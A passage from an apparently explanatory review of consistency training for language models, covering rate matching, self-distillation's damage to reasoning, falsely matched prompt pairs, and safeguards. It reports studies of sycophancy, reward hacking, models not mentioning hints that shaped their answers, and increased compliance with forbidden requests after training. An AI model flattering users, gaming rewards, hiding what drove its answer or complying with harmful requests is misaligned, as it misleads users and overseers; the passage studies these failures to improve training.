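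Rate matching did not clearly reduce clean accuracy. Llama scored 13% before training, 16% after BCT and 18% after rate matching. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11%, 14% and 10%, respectively. These differences are within the margin of error.

The paper argues that ACT would also hide cues, but the experiment did not include ACT. ACT does not directly train the wording of an answer, and it leaves the hint's states unconstrained, so the model can still read them. But making the states in the rest of the prompt resemble those from a prompt without the hint might make the model less likely to mention it.

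Rate matching doesn't solve the problem of bad clean behaviour, because if a model flatters users in 60% of its clean answers, the target rate is 60%. The method can instead use the lowest rate among several versions of a prompt as its target, which would help if at least one version produced good behaviour. All the experiments used a single clean prompt as the reference, so this option is untested.

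### Answers written with extra information

Copying can also fail when the target answer depends on information the trained model won't have. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in mathematics. The model learns from another instance of itself that sees a worked solution the learner doesn't have.

They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 800 of its own correct answers. The model wrote these answers unaided in one version and with access to the solution in the other. The last three columns give scores on mathematics tests.

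| Training answers | Average length | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.8% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written unaided | About 12,000 tokens | 51.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution | About 2,000 tokens | 20.2% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in scores after self-distillation to the loss of expressions of doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared an average of 183 times in each unaided response, but only 9 times in each response written with the full solution. A model that is given the solution doesn't need to check its work, but a student that copies this style fails to check its own work when it should. To test the explanation, they penalised ten such words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores fell, though less than after self-distillation. Responses also became shorter, so the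 test doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from that of showing less working.

On-policy training did not prevent the damage. With a frozen teacher that was given the full solution, the same model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher was given the solution without its chain of thought. Slowly updating the teacher toward the student made the drop larger, probably because the two made each other more confident. This is another reason to freeze the reference model.

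In consistency training, the perturbation usually adds text to the clean prompt, as hints and jailbreaks do, so the reference model sees no solution that is hidden from the trained model. BCT's targets are closer to the unaided answers in this experiment, which did little harm. The warning applies more directly when a perturbation removes information. If a typo makes a dose unreadable, the reference model can still read the dose in the clean prompt and answer confidently. Training the model to copy that answer would teach it to guess when it should ask what the dose is.

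### A pair that should not match

A clean prompt and its perturbed version can have different right answers. Suppose a user writes, "The label says to take this tablet with food. I only drink water before noon. When should I take it?" The right answer is "with lunch". A program that changes words at random then replaces "with" by "without". The right answer is now "in the morning", but the program records the change as noise, so the model is trained to keep answering "with lunch".

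Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to each prompt 95% of the time and the other answer 5% of the time. The trained model starts as an exact copy, so it has nothing to fix. But the forward KL between its two responses is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = 2.65$$

Training can bring the consistency loss to zero only by making the model say "with lunch" 95% of the time on both prompts. Its accuracy on the "without food" label then falls from 95% to 5%. Neither clean accuracy nor agreement between the two prompts shows this drop, because clean accuracy stays the same and the answers now agree.

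Representation matching fails in the same way. Every token after the changed word is identical in the two prompts, so ACT trains the model's activations on those tokens to match. If the loss reaches zero, the model begins its answer as though the label read "with". Later answer tokens can still attend to "without", but by then the model may have written the wrong advice. A clean anchor doesn't prevent this if it covers only the "with food" prompt.

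The error could extend beyond prompts about tablets if the model learns to give "without" less weight in general. No experiment has tested this exact pair, but the synonym training described earlier similarly made text classifiers more likely to overlook antonyms.

Pairs in published training sets can also have this problem. Africa and Mani give an example in which the clean prompt asks what to do with emergency savings, and the perturbed prompt adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns. A good adviser should still protect an emergency fund, but risk tolerance normally matters in financial advice, and a model trained on many such pairs could learn to ignore it.

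### Safeguards and their evidence

The most direct safeguard is to check the clean answer before using it as a target. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in clean form, and RAISED kept only runs that completed the task. Support for these filters comes mainly from reasoning, because neither team's main comparisons isolate the filter's effect.

There is better evidence that indirect filters can fail. Africa and Mani tested a method that kept an answer only if it agreed with the model's answer in at least one other format, but sycophancy still rose by 4.2 points on average. In another test, a separate reward model chose the best of several answers, and sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. A filter therefore needs to check for the specific failure, for instance by comparing the answer with the true greatest common divisor.

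Another option, which Africa and Mani recommend, is to treat stable failures such as sycophancy before any consistency training. They base this on the Llama 3.1 8B models, where the self-labelling methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in the instruction-tuned version. This comparison covers one pair of models, and instruction tuning made little difference to the other three failures.

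A developer could also take the targets from a better-behaved model. In one test, replacing half the labels with those of an 8B model that had not learned to cheat raised the average reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. Labels from a 70B model lowered it from 24.9% to 2.4%. Both starting figures come from training without replacement, so gaps of about five points may be noise. The larger changes suggest that a stronger model isn't always a better source of targets.

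For a pair like the tablet labels, the designer should remove the false match and train the "without food" prompt on its own correct answer. Adding the correct pair while keeping the false one isn't enough, because with equal weights, forward KL is lowest at the average of the two targets, so the model gives each answer half the time.

Related methods provide evidence for adding pairs whose answers should differ. In Chen and colleagues' work on text classifiers, pushing antonym versions apart made antonym attacks less successful but weakened protection against synonyms. RAISED's agents completed fewer tasks when their training left out legitimate instructions that resemble injections. The main BCT and ACT experiments on hints and jailbreaks used only pairs whose answers should agree, sometimes with general instructions as an anchor, so they did not measure whether adding pairs that should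 differ helps with those losses.

Developers also need to retest the model after training, including for failures they did not target. Africa and Mani measured harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, using a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. Some of these models had become less prone to the failure the researchers had induced, so testing only for that failure would have missed the increase.
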